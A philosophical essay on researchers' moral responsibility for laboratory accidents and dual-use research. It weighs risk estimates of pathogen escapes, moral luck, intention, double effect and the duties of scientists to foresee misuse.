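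A real accident can involve both doing and enabling harm. In 1979, someone at a Soviet military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours. The official toll was 66 deaths (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). Taken alone, removing the filter resembles removing a rock from in front of a rolling cart, which many philosophers would call enabling harm. But the staff were also running the machines that sent anthrax to the vent, which is like setting the cart rolling. Together they did harm, even if the person who removed the filter only enabled it.

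If Vera sends the virus to a colleague who knows what it is, chooses to handle it in a badly run laboratory, and lets it escape, she may merely enable the accident. The colleague's knowledge matters. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that in 2005 laboratories in 18 countries received an H2N2 influenza virus, a type that no longer circulated in people, because somebody had accidentally included it in a set of test samples. If it had escaped from a laboratory whose staff thought it was something harmless, the sender could hardly have argued that the staff had chosen to accept the risk.

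### The 2014 estimate and Fouchier's reply

How much risk a researcher imposes depends on how likely an escape is and how bad it would be. In 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), who supported the pause, offered an illustrative calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. It concerns a year's work on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus in one laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels:

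1. American level 3 laboratories had reported 4 infections of staff, set against 2,044 laboratory-years of work. This is about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.
2. Models put the chance that one such infection would spread out of control at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying by 0.2 per cent gives a chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.
3. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. If between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected died, the deaths would number between about 17 million and 1.6 billion.
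4. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives an expected toll of about 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

(The article as first printed gives 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths at the third step, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The highest result is nearly a thousand times the lowest, mainly because nobody knew how deadly the altered virus would be in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby give reasons why the figures might be too high, such as the extra precautions in many influenza laboratories. The figures might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include work at other safety levels, so the true rate of infection at level 3 was probably higher than 0.2 per cent.

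Fouchier, whose H5N1 experiments had started the controversy, replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that the calculation ignored the safeguards in his own laboratory. None of the reported American infections involved a virus, so he began with a rate below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He divided this by 10 to account for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs, and said that this factor was an assumption. He then allowed for a vaccine that prevents 65 per cent of infections and a drug that prevents 80 per cent. For a laboratory with ten workers, he calculated less than one infection in a million years.

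He also lowered his estimate of the chance that an infection would spread. He divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone who might have been exposed, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
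|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected | About 0.2% per laboratory-year | Less than once in a million years |
| The infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Both happen | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year | Less than once in 33 billion years |

The main disagreement is over whether to start from how often laboratories have failed or from how well their safeguards should work. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factors of 10 and 100 arbitrary. They argued that Fouchier had counted some protections twice, because many of the workers in the American records were already vaccinated and had prompt treatment. They also pointed to three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, in which staff had sent dangerous material out of containment believing it was harmless.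 When that happens, even the best cabinets in the sending laboratory can't protect the people who receive the material.

This last objection seems to refute the figure of 33 billion years. Suppose that each year there is one chance in 100,000 that somebody takes a live sample out by mistake and a person in an unprepared laboratory catches it, and a 5 per cent chance that the infection then spreads. The chance of spread by that route alone is one in two million per year, more than ten thousand times Fouchier's total. Several of his safeguards also depend on workers noticing an exposure, since a worker who doesn't notice gets neither the drug nor the quarantine. This doesn't show that his laboratory was as risky as the average one. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that the laboratory should get some credit for its precautions, and left impartial assessors to decide how much.

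### The influenza of 1977

People who worry about escapes often cite an H1N1 influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977. It was mild and mainly affected people aged 26 or younger. Many older people were already immune because the virus was almost identical to ones that had circulated around 1950 and then disappeared.

Influenza viruses change quickly as they pass from person to person, but the H1N1 virus that re-emerged in 1977 had hardly changed in a quarter of a century. According to *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, scientists at first suggested that it had lain dormant or evolved slowly in some animal, but now generally assume that it had been in a laboratory freezer.

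How the 1977 H1N1 virus got out of the freezer is less clear. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* compares three explanations: a biological weapon, a laboratory accident, and a vaccine trial that went wrong. Rozo and Gronvall, who wrote the paper, think the vaccine trial is the most likely. Many samples of the virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, as viruses weakened for live vaccines typically do. Chinese and Soviet scientists were working on such vaccines, and an outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had renewed interest in H1N1. A former director of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences told a colleague that the virus came from trials in which several thousand military recruits were exposed to live H1N1. A single laboratory accident would not explain as well why the virus appeared at almost the same time in three places in north-eastern China.

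The evidence is circumstantial, and the cause is still disputed. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues describe the outbreak as an accidental release during laboratory activities but also suspect an incompletely weakened vaccine strain. Williams and colleagues still list both a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial as leading hypotheses.

Rozo and Gronvall conclude that the 1977 epidemic is little guide to the risk of an escape from a modern laboratory. That is fair if a trial was the source, because giving people a live virus is very different from keeping it in a sealed cabinet. That difference matters less for responsibility. Whoever ran such a trial wanted to protect people from influenza, and the virus then spread through people who had no idea where it came from. The danger was also foreseeable. In April 1976, experts at a World Health Organization meeting urged extreme caution with live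 vaccines made from the new American H1N1 strain, because the vaccine virus might spread.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has focused more on what happens after a laboratory infection than on how often such infections occur. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulates a community of 1,000 people, including 20 laboratory workers, one of whom catches a virus like the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine testing, 50 or more people were infected within 100 days in 42 per cent of the simulations. Testing the workers once a week lowered this to between 20 and 30 per cent, depending on how good the tests were and how quickly infected workers were isolated. With five tests a week, it was still 12 to 19 per cent.

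These figures don't directly replace those of 2014, because they concern an outbreak of 50 people rather than a pandemic, and the virus isn't influenza. But the model includes people who spread the virus before they have symptoms or without ever having any. Such spread is a serious problem for safeguards that depend on somebody noticing an infection.

Cohen and colleagues cite Klotz's estimate of the chance of an escape, which is based on reported releases from 2003 to 2017. He put the chance of a release into the community at about 16 per cent over five years for 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu, and the chance of a pandemic at about 2.5 per cent. Cohen and colleagues think the overall risk is probably higher, because Klotz considered only one class of pathogen and the number of high-security laboratories has grown.

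Historical counts of laboratory incidents are also improving. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues found 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. A larger study, *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900–2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,126 incidents of all kinds. It identified 148 outbreaks and 81 deaths, according to CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*. Estimating a probability from these counts would require knowing how much risky work laboratories did in the same period and how many incidents went unreported. Williams and colleagues add that the record overrepresents accidents of moderate severity, because people overlook the mild ones and dispute the origin of the worst. They describe all the assessments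 of future risk in their survey as "extremely tentative".

Forecasts of pandemics caused by research can depend heavily on one old case. *Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the 1977 pandemic as the only one research has ever caused and assumes that risky research keeps growing at 2.5 per cent a year. It estimates a 56 per cent chance of another such pandemic within the ten years from 2024. Counting COVID-19 as a second case raises this to 76 per cent. The author thinks both figures are too high, partly because safety has improved since the 1970s.

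Vera cannot look up the probability that her virus will escape, but she knows that laboratories as careful as hers have had accidents and that one infected worker may be enough to start an outbreak.

### The argument from natural pandemics

Fouchier also had a reply that doesn't depend on his laboratory's safety. Influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century, so he thought the next one was far more likely to come from nature. On this view, people who stop the research don't keep anyone safe, because they leave the world less prepared for a virus that is coming anyway. When influenza researchers ended their moratorium on the H5N1 experiments in 2013, they gave a similar reason, which Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues (2022) quote in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The argument can be set out like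 this:

1. A dangerous pandemic is likely to arise in nature whether or not anyone does the research.
2. The research would prevent some of the deaths from it.
3. The research can be expected to prevent more deaths than it causes through accidents.
4. Failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one, if other things are equal.
5. So refusing to do the research is worse than doing it.

The first premise is true of pandemics in general. One natural pandemic every 30 years amounts to a chance of about 3 per cent a year. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from American research on potentially pandemic pathogens at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a quarter of such research is American, so the worldwide figure would be 0.008 to 0.4 per cent. A natural pandemic would then be about eight to four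 hundred times as likely as an accidental one from this research. Tieman, Oliboni and Campos (2025), in *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, call high-containment laboratories "arguably of higher concern" than natural emergence, since they hold the most dangerous pathogens and tend to be in cities. But their model compares countries and doesn't estimate how likely a leak is.

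Even if natural pandemics are much more likely, this doesn't justify adding to them. Lightning may start more forest fires than campers do, but campers still have to put their fires out. The first premise helps only together with the second.

The first premise alone does not excuse Vera on the grounds that her victims might have died anyway. American funding criteria from 2013 required that the virus could also arise through natural evolution, but this is much weaker than saying that it would. Even if a natural outbreak were certain, Vera would be in the position of Sassan, the assassin who still killed his victim even though a colleague stood ready to shoot.

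Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt the second premise. They point out that nobody has ever spotted an influenza virus in humans before it caused a pandemic, so it is unclear that knowing which mutations to look for would give a useful warning. They also argue that spending the money on vaccines or safer experiments may prevent deaths too, so the dangerous research should get credit only for the deaths it prevents beyond what those alternatives would. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) make a related point in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, citing the Nuremberg Code's requirement that an experiment's benefits be unattainable by safer means.

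Fouchier's two replies are also in some tension. He argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. The more such viruses differ from a human pandemic strain, the less dangerous an escape would be, but the experiments may also reveal less about that strain. Fouchier answered that animal results can still teach scientists how airborne transmission works, provided that scientists check the results before applying them to humans. This is reasonable for basic science, but it makes the promised benefit of saving lives more distant.

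### Deaths caused and deaths not prevented

Suppose, though, that the first three premises are true, and that an experiment can be expected to cause 100 deaths through accidents and prevent 150 natural ones (these numbers are invented). A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, will say that Vera should go ahead. A person who dies of an escaped virus loses as much as a person who dies of a natural one, and the experiment can be expected to reduce total deaths by 50.

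Someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it can't reason in this way. If Vera goes ahead and the virus escapes, she is among the people who killed its victims. If she refuses and a natural pandemic comes, she is among the people who could have prevented some of the deaths but didn't. On this view, the deaths she helps cause count more heavily in her decision than the deaths she fails to prevent, so the fourth premise is false and a surplus of 50 may not be enough.

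It is harder to say how large the surplus must be, because Vera doesn't know that anyone will die. It would be absurd to stop ambulances unless they saved ten times as many people as they ran over, so perhaps the difference between doing and allowing harm matters less when the risk to each person is very small. The comparison is somewhat weaker for an experiment that could start a pandemic, though, because an ambulance accident can't kill a million people.

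Consequentialist reasoning counts against the research if the expected toll from accidents is near the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and the benefits are slight. And someone who gives extra weight to doing harm could accept an experiment that carried a tiny risk and was very likely to stop a pandemic. The two views differ only when the research would prevent more deaths than it caused, but not many more.

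### Whether a risk wrongs anyone when nothing happens

Now suppose the virus never escapes. Vera finishes the experiment, destroys the samples and retires. Did she wrong the people in the town by exposing them to the risk?

There is a simple case that Vera did not wrong the residents. Nobody fell ill or was made worse off, so a resident who complained twenty years later could not name any loss. Everyone who drives or cooks with gas also puts the neighbours at some risk, and it would be strange if we all wronged one another every day.

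A person can be wronged without being harmed, as when someone wanders around your house while you are on holiday and leaves everything as it was. Similarly, if a man points a revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger for fun, the gun may not fire and the stranger may never find out. The man has still surely wronged the stranger, and not merely shown bad character, because he treated another person's life as something he was free to gamble with.

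This explanation also shows why most drivers wrong nobody. They have a decent reason for the trip, the risk is small, and the people they pass impose similar risks in return. A risk seems to wrong the people exposed to it if the person who imposes it lacks a good enough justification, even if no harm follows. Whether a justified risk also requires their consent is a further question. The town has a complaint if Vera skipped an easy precaution to save an afternoon, but not if her experiment was important and she could not have made it safer.

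The risk to any one person may look trivial even when the total is large. At the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, 1,700 expected deaths among 7 billion people is about one chance in four million for each person. Few of us would complain about a neighbour who exposed us to that risk. At the top of the range it is about one in 4,400, which we could reasonably complain about. If we considered only how strongly each person could complain, we might approve the low-risk version without noticing the 1,700 expected deaths. A justification therefore has to consider both the size of each person's risk and the number of people who bear it.

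### Two equally careless laboratories

Ines and Karl run similar laboratories. Both are supposed to check that virus samples are dead before sending them out, but both have let their staff skip the check because it takes two days. Each laboratory sends out a tube. The virus in Karl's tube happens to be dead, but the virus in Ines's is alive and causes an outbreak that kills forty people.

Almost everyone would blame Ines more. Yet she and Karl made the same decision for the same reason with the same information, and neither could control whether the virus in a particular tube had survived. If people deserve blame only for what they can control, Ines and Karl deserve the same amount. Philosophers have called this conflict the problem of moral luck since Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel wrote about it in 1976.

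One response is that we are mistaken to blame Ines more than Karl. In ordinary life an outbreak is some evidence that a laboratory was careless, and we may go on treating it as evidence even in a story where we know that both were equally careless. We also hear about Ines on the news and never hear about Karl. This response seems right, but it doesn't settle how much blame each deserves. Either Karl deserves the contempt we feel for someone who carelessly killed forty people, or Ines deserves only a reprimand for skipping a check, and both conclusions are hard to accept.

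A better response separates how much blame people deserve from what they have to answer for. Ines and Karl were equally careless, and a person who knew all the facts should think equally badly of them. But Ines has forty deaths to answer for, and Karl has none. The families can demand an explanation, and perhaps compensation, from her but not from him. After the H5N1 moratorium ended, the HIV researcher Simon Wain-Hobson asked who would be responsible, and who would be compensated, if a pathogen leaked and caused an outbreak. Those questions arise only for Ines. In the survey about John and the cart, people tended to want compensation from him for pushing it even when he was blameless, which fits this view.

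Some people will find this too lenient on Ines, because they think she is guiltier than Karl for what happened, even though they were equally careless. They may be right that guilt can depend on luck, but it would be unwise to run laboratories on that basis. If only Ines faces consequences, Karl and everyone else whose tubes have been harmless so far will probably keep skipping the check. The American policy of 2026 avoids this by penalising researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work, even if nobody is hurt.

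Luck also plays a smaller part than it first appears, because what people do after a mistake matters too. In the UK Cabinet Office's risk scenario *Accidental work-related (laboratory) release of a hazardous pathogen*, the more likely outcome is that an exposed worker reports it at once, gets treatment and infects nobody. If Ines heard on Saturday that her tube was live and waited until Monday to warn anyone, her delay, rather than luck, would make her more to blame than Karl.

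## What the researcher intended, foresaw or should have foreseen

Ines and Karl wanted to save two days on each shipment, and neither wanted anybody to fall ill. If people are responsible only for what they intend, Ines can tell the forty families that she did not intend the outbreak, and she owes them nothing more.

Researchers whose work makes harm possible usually did not intend the harm. Vera meant to speed up vaccines, and the mousepox scientists meant to control mice. How much this reduces their responsibility depends on what they knew, what they would have found out if they had looked, and how good their reasons were for going ahead.

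### The straight rule and the wide view

The philosopher John Mackie used the name "straight rule" for the view that people are responsible only for what they intend. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, John Forge attributes the same view to Peter Strawson and John Austin, and complains that it has become a kind of orthodoxy without a convincing argument. The view has some appeal because people explain their actions by saying what they intend.

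Forge's example is a physicist who works on reprocessing spent nuclear fuel rods. Reprocessing can provide new fuel for power stations and deal with hazardous waste, but it can also yield uranium and plutonium for bombs. If asked why she does this work, the physicist will truthfully mention the fuel and the waste. By the straight rule she is not responsible for any bombs, although she knows that people could make them.

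Forge asks why responsibility should be limited to what people have a reason for doing. The rule could be extended to the physicist by counting the side effect among her reasons, since she knew the fuel could go into weapons and this made no difference to her choice. It would still not cover a second physicist who has never considered other uses of plutonium. Forge's "wide view" covers both, because it makes scientists responsible for what they intend and what they foresee, and they can also be responsible for what they should have foreseen.

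People can be at fault for failing to foresee something only if they had a duty to look for it. Forge compares scientists to a railway guard, who must check that the carriage doors are closed before the train leaves. If someone falls out of an open door, the guard is to blame, but a passenger who also failed to notice the door is not. Forge thinks scientists have a similar duty because science affects people profoundly, sometimes for the worse.

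The duty does not require researchers to foresee everything. Newton could not have known every use of his theory of gravitation. But Forge thinks that publishing everything physicists knew about uranium in 1939 and 1940 would probably have encouraged the Nazis to try harder to build a bomb. He calls Frédéric Joliot-Curie irresponsible for publishing nuclear data after another physicist, Leo Szilard, had urged him not to. The data were wrong and German scientists seem to have ignored them, but Forge doesn't accept this as an excuse. He also points out that scientists already have to predict the useful applications of their work when they apply for grants, so they could list the harmful ones too.

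On the wide view, the physicist may still go ahead with the fuel project if she can justify it. But Forge wants her to reason as if the bomb were the main object of the research, and then to cite the good use as a reason not to abandon it. This is almost the reverse of the benefit defense, because she has to start from the risk. Forge also counts a good use only if it prevents harm, which may be too strict. Recorded music has improved many lives without preventing much harm, and it would be odd if such gains counted for nothing against a modest risk.

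### Recklessness and negligence

Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, describes two ways of being at fault for something one did not intend. Following Joel Feinberg, she calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but are at fault for not knowing. Suppose a man burns the brush off his field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to other people's land. He was negligent if it never occurred to him that the fire might spread, and reckless if he realised it might and didn't care. He is responsible for the damage in either case.

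By these definitions Ines and Karl were both reckless, because they knew that their staff were skipping the check and had no good reason to allow it. If they had never asked how the staff prepared the tubes, they would have been negligent. Similarly, an author is reckless if she sees that readers could easily kill people with her method, knows that it has little other use, and publishes it to get a promotion. She is negligent if she publishes the same paper without considering how it could be used.

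Both definitions depend on the word "unreasonable". A driver who speeds through a city to get an injured person to hospital knows that it is dangerous, but may be justified. Heather Douglas gives a shorter definition in her later essay for Upworthy Science, on which it is reckless to recognise plausible harmful effects and do nothing about them. This differs slightly from the earlier definitions. Vera might recognise a slight danger that she can't reduce, and publish because people urgently need the vaccines. She has done nothing about the danger, but the risk may be reasonable, in which case she isn't reckless in the earlier sense.

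According to Feinberg, negligent people may weigh a risk too hastily, refuse to see how large it is, judge it badly despite their best efforts, or fail to think about it at all. These failures don't seem equally bad. A scientist who avoids the biosafety officer because she suspects what he will say is very close to reckless. It is much harder to blame someone who consulted widely, thought about it for a week, and still misjudged the risk.

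### When ignorance is no excuse

"I didn't know" is often a good excuse, but not if the person ought to have known. Suppose Vera publishes her method without realising that anyone could poison people with it. There are several ways this could have come about:

- A chemist in the next office would have told her over lunch, but she never mentioned the work to him.
- The poisonous use depends on a discovery that someone in another field makes ten years later.
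- A toxicologist could have found the danger, but only by studying the method for six months.

Vera is clearly negligent in the first case and clearly not in the second. The third is harder, and seems to depend on how bad the harm could be and how much time the study would take. Six months of a toxicologist's time is too much to require for a new way of labelling samples, but not for an experiment that might make a virus more contagious.

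Courts often decide such questions by asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Heather Douglas thinks this test may be easier to apply to scientists than to other people, because they work in close communities and constantly discuss the implications of their research. Looking at what their colleagues were worried about at the time is a good way to identify a scientist who ignored a well-known danger. It is less useful if a whole field has overlooked the danger. Neither of the mousepox committees, for example, asked about misuse. If scientists only had to foresee what their colleagues actually discuss, they could all become blameless by never discussing misuse. Douglas accepts that scientists may not be used to thinking fully about the implications of their work and may have to do so more. The test must therefore be what their colleagues should have been worried about, which is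 harder to learn from the journals.

It has become harder to claim that nobody expects scientists to think about misuse. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, an international network of science academies, issued a statement on biosecurity that the academies of more than 60 countries endorsed. Shinomiya and colleagues report that the panel asked scientists to consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work and to recognise that a good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse.

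### The doctrine of double effect

Many philosophers think that intention still matters a great deal, even though people are responsible for more than they intend. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to bring about a foreseen harm that it would be wrong to intend. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who thought that private people must never kill intentionally but may use lethal force against an attacker, because they need only intend to save their own lives. In her chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, Suzanne Uniacke lists the doctrine's four conditions:

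1. The act itself is morally good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act and not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

People apply the doctrine to bombing a military target when civilians are nearby, and to giving a dying patient painkillers that slow the breathing.

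Uniacke suggests testing whether a bad effect is intended by asking whether the agent would still achieve their aim if the effect unexpectedly did not happen. Vera would still have everything she wanted if nobody misused her method, so by this test she does not intend the misuse. Another researcher might publish a dangerous method in the hope that a small attack will frighten the government into paying for vaccines. His plan depends on the attack, so it fails the second and third conditions, however many lives the vaccines would save.

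By this test, Fouchier and Kawaoka did not intend the harm their H5N1 experiments might do, even though they deliberately looked for the property that made the virus dangerous. The harm would be people falling ill and dying, and neither scientist wanted or needed that to happen. But because they had looked for that property on purpose, they could not have said afterwards that the danger took them by surprise.

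Uniacke doesn't think dual-use cases are standard instances of double effect. In a standard case the bad effect is certain or very likely, the agent usually can't avoid it, and it follows directly from the act. The driver whose brakes fail, for instance, knows she will hit the pedestrian if she swerves. A researcher knows only that misuse is possible, often has no idea how likely it is, and would contribute to the harm only through someone else's decision. Uniacke thinks the doctrine could in principle cover harm that other people do, but the fourth condition is hard to apply. In fuller statements of the doctrine, harm that is certain weighs more than harm that is only probable, other things being equal, but this is little help to a researcher who can't estimate the probability.

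Uniacke says that even under the doctrine, agents remain responsible for the bad effects they foresee, and by her two conditions these include what Vera's reader does. The doctrine also requires agents to achieve the good effect without the bad one if they can, so the driver has to sound her horn. By the same reasoning, Vera should leave a dangerous detail out of her paper if vaccine makers can manage without it, unless leaving it out would have some other serious drawback.

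The doctrine therefore does not support the benefit defense. Vera has to weigh the harm to satisfy the fourth condition, and even if the benefits are greater, she has to avoid as much of the harm as she can. Satisfying all four conditions shows only that she may publish, not that she ought to.

Uniacke defends the first three conditions against consequentialists by arguing that if we simply tried to save as many people as possible, we would be committed to killing some innocent people as a means of saving others, for example by using one as a human shield. This is a good reason to care about intention in general, but hardly any researcher in the dual-use debate wants to use victims in this way. Well-meaning researchers easily satisfy the first three conditions, whether they are careful or careless, so almost everything depends on whether the good is great enough and whether they could have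 avoided the harm.

### Whether science is an exception

Some scientists would accept this for drivers and arms dealers but think research is different. In its strongest form, scientific isolationism is the view that people making decisions about a scientific project are never morally required to assess how others are likely to use the knowledge. Thomas Douglas distinguishes it from the political view that governments should leave scientists alone. Someone can oppose all censorship and still think scientists should consider what readers will do with a paper before publishing it.

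Thomas Douglas argues against isolationism by comparing science with other trades:

1. Most people think that arms manufacturers should consider the risk of misuse before they sell weapons.
2. They think the same about firms that make parts with mostly harmless uses, and about firms that sell cleaning chemicals from which people can also make illegal drugs.
3. Scientific knowledge is also a tool that people can use well or badly.
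4. So people who produce or spread scientific knowledge should, at least sometimes, consider its likely uses too.

The comparison with other trades creates only a presumption, which an isolationist could overcome by finding a relevant difference between them and science. Scientists' lack of intent to cause misuse is not enough, because arms manufacturers also say they don't intend it. Thomas Douglas thinks this may weaken the manufacturers' obligation somewhat but does not remove it. A better reply is that a scientist planning an experiment doesn't yet know what she will discover, whereas a chemical firm knows what it is selling. The comparison is therefore stronger for publishing a result than for starting the work.

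Another possible difference is that knowledge is valuable in itself. The Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1947 that artificial limits on the subject matter of science were "unthinkable". But something can be valuable without being more important than everything else. Heather Douglas observes that we would not hand over our children for chemical tests, even if that were the best way to learn what the chemicals do to people. Thomas Douglas adds that if knowledge always came first, governments should fund hospitals and schools only to the extent that they helped science.

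Ehni describes a different objection from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas thought scientists could reasonably claim complete freedom if science were pure contemplation and changed nothing in the world. Outside mathematics and cosmology, science is no longer like that, because scientists depend on technology for their instruments and take much of their direction from technological needs. If Jonas is right, Guillemin could not excuse scientists by saying that only engineers and politicians deal with applications.

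Perhaps scientists are exempt because of their job. Heather Douglas distinguishes the general responsibilities that everyone has from the role responsibilities that come with a position. Scientists' role responsibilities include reporting their data honestly, responding to criticism, reviewing one another's papers and training their successors. Taking on a role usually adds to a person's responsibilities. New parents, for example, acquire duties to their child and keep their other duties. But some roles remove a responsibility. A defence lawyer doesn't have to report a client's past crimes, although Douglas thinks other people would have to.

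The lawyer's exemption is acceptable because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crimes. Heather Douglas argues that nobody has a comparable job in science, and that nobody could do it fully without supervising scientists at every stage, which would destroy their independence. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found that this was impossible. It is hard to imagine anyone outside the project thinking of the question.

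In her view, scientists have the same duty to take care as drivers. But scientists can do much more damage, and the situations they face are nearly always unfamiliar.

### The argument from uncertainty

Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that when scientists discovered radium, nobody knew it would be useful in hospitals. She was defending research with no obvious benefits, but an isolationist can make the same argument about research with no obvious dangers. If nobody can predict what people will do with a discovery, there seems little point in asking scientists to try.

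Thomas Douglas says that scientists often don't know what a project will reveal, and that they don't know how people will use what it reveals. He then considers two conclusions that someone might draw from this uncertainty.

Trying to predict the uses of knowledge is not always futile. Suppose there is a clear way to make a weapon from some finding, and there is evidence that a terrorist group wants such a weapon. That finding is surely more likely to contribute to terrorism than one for which neither is true. This prediction may be very rough, but it is better than nothing.

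The second conclusion is that predictions are possible but not worth the trouble. A scientist who spent a month on the possible misuse of every paper would have little time for science. Thomas Douglas replies that a specialist agency could do much of the predicting, and that scientists could often rely on simple rules of thumb, such as expecting more military use of research with obvious applications in war. He also gives the example of a government deciding whether to let its manufacturers sell weapons to rebels in a civil war. Predicting who will have those weapons in ten years and what they will do with them is extremely hard, but few people would conclude that the government can ignore the question. Unless the uses of research are much harder to predict than that, scientists can't ignore them either.

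This argument is also hard to combine with the benefit defense. If Vera says that nobody can tell where research will lead, she can't also justify her work by the vaccines it will lead to. She might answer that the benefits are easier to predict, because she is working towards them and knows the people who make vaccines, whereas she has never met a poisoner. That is a fair point, but it gives her reason to consult someone who knows more about poisoners rather than ignore them.

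### Five criteria for preventable harm

Even if scientists must think about misuse, it doesn't follow that they must prevent all of it. Kuhlau, Eriksson and colleagues (2008), in *Taking Due Care*, propose five criteria for deciding which harms life scientists have an obligation to prevent:

1. Preventing the harm is within their professional responsibility.
2. It is within their professional capacity and ability.
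3. The harm is reasonably foreseeable.
4. The harm is proportionally greater than the benefits.
5. Nobody could prevent the harm more easily by other means.

Kuhlau and colleagues conclude that preventing bioterrorism in general is beyond the responsibility of life scientists. They do think it is reasonable to expect scientists to consider the harmful implications of their research, protect sensitive materials and knowledge, and report activities that worry them.

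The mousepox result is a useful test of these criteria because the researchers were not looking for it. They decided first to do the experiment and then to publish what they found, and the criteria give different results for each decision.

The experiment was the scientists' own work and they could have chosen not to do it, so it meets the first two criteria. Foreseeability is harder to judge. They had foreseen that the mouse virus might be deadly, and they had containment for it. Foreseeing that someone might apply the idea to smallpox takes more imagination. The four earlier papers that Ron Jackson mentioned make publication easier to defend, since they left less that was new in the mousepox paper. But the more those papers contained, the harder it is to say that nobody could have foreseen the result. Even so, the risk must have looked small beside the damage that plagues of mice do, so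 the fourth criterion probably wasn't met, and the scientists had no obligation to abandon the experiment.

The result had surprised the scientists, but they knew what they had found by the time they decided to publish, so the third criterion was plainly met. The fourth was in dispute because people disagreed about whether the paper would do more harm than good. The fifth may not have been met either. An attacker would have needed smallpox virus, and guarding the remaining stocks may have been an easier way to prevent an attack than suppressing an idea that other people might have had. On balance, the criteria support an obligation to stop and ask for advice, which the scientists did, but not an obligation to keep the result secret.

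Forge would be stricter. He thinks that if there is some risk that people will use research for bad ends, the results should go only to trusted colleagues. Kuhlau and colleagues are more lenient, partly because they emphasise harm that is foreseeable and highly probable. An attack with altered smallpox was never highly probable, but high probability seems the wrong test for a very great harm, since a one per cent chance of an epidemic that kills millions is well worth preventing. Kuhlau and others later proposed a principle that fits the case better. As quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, it requires the scientific community to take precautions when there is "serious and credible concern" about a threat to health or security. The philosopher Steve Clarke has asked what this principle adds, because a proper cost-benefit analysis would already include plausible and serious risks.

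The second criterion also raises the question of how to judge scientists who cannot recognise misuse because they were never taught to. In Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013), Kuhlau says that the scientific community should help its members develop this ability and encourage them to discuss dual-use research. If a young scientist misses a danger because she never had such help, the blame may lie with the people who trained her rather than with her.

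### Whether intent is the wrong focus

In *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones argues that people who debate dual-use research pay too much attention to what researchers intended. Knowledge moves between fields and countries, and other people adapt it in ways that are hard to predict. His examples are COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, which raised worries about long-term surveillance, and AI systems that researchers develop and other people later use where oversight is fragmented. He would rather ask who is in a position to notice a risk, and what they are able and willing to do about it.

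This is a good criticism of the straight rule, but Forge, Uniacke and Heather Douglas had all rejected the idea that people answer only for what they intend. Williams-Jones adds that foresight can also be divided. The scientist who designs a contact-tracing app may know exactly what data it collects but nothing about the police's plans, while an official knows the plans but not the data, so neither can foresee the whole harm alone. If each could have learned the rest by asking the other, both may be negligent. Williams-Jones says that sharing responsibility in this way doesn't diminish it.

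In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel (2024) also thinks that intention is not enough, but he still gives it a role. He compares three views of what makes something dual use: its own properties, the intentions of the people who have it, and the social relations in which they exchange it. He prefers the third view but includes the other two in it. Nuclear material is dangerous whatever anyone intends, and almost any harmless object can become a weapon if someone decides to use it as one. A well-meaning researcher who works with a malevolent partner may also contribute to something that no one would have expected from the research itself or from her own intentions.

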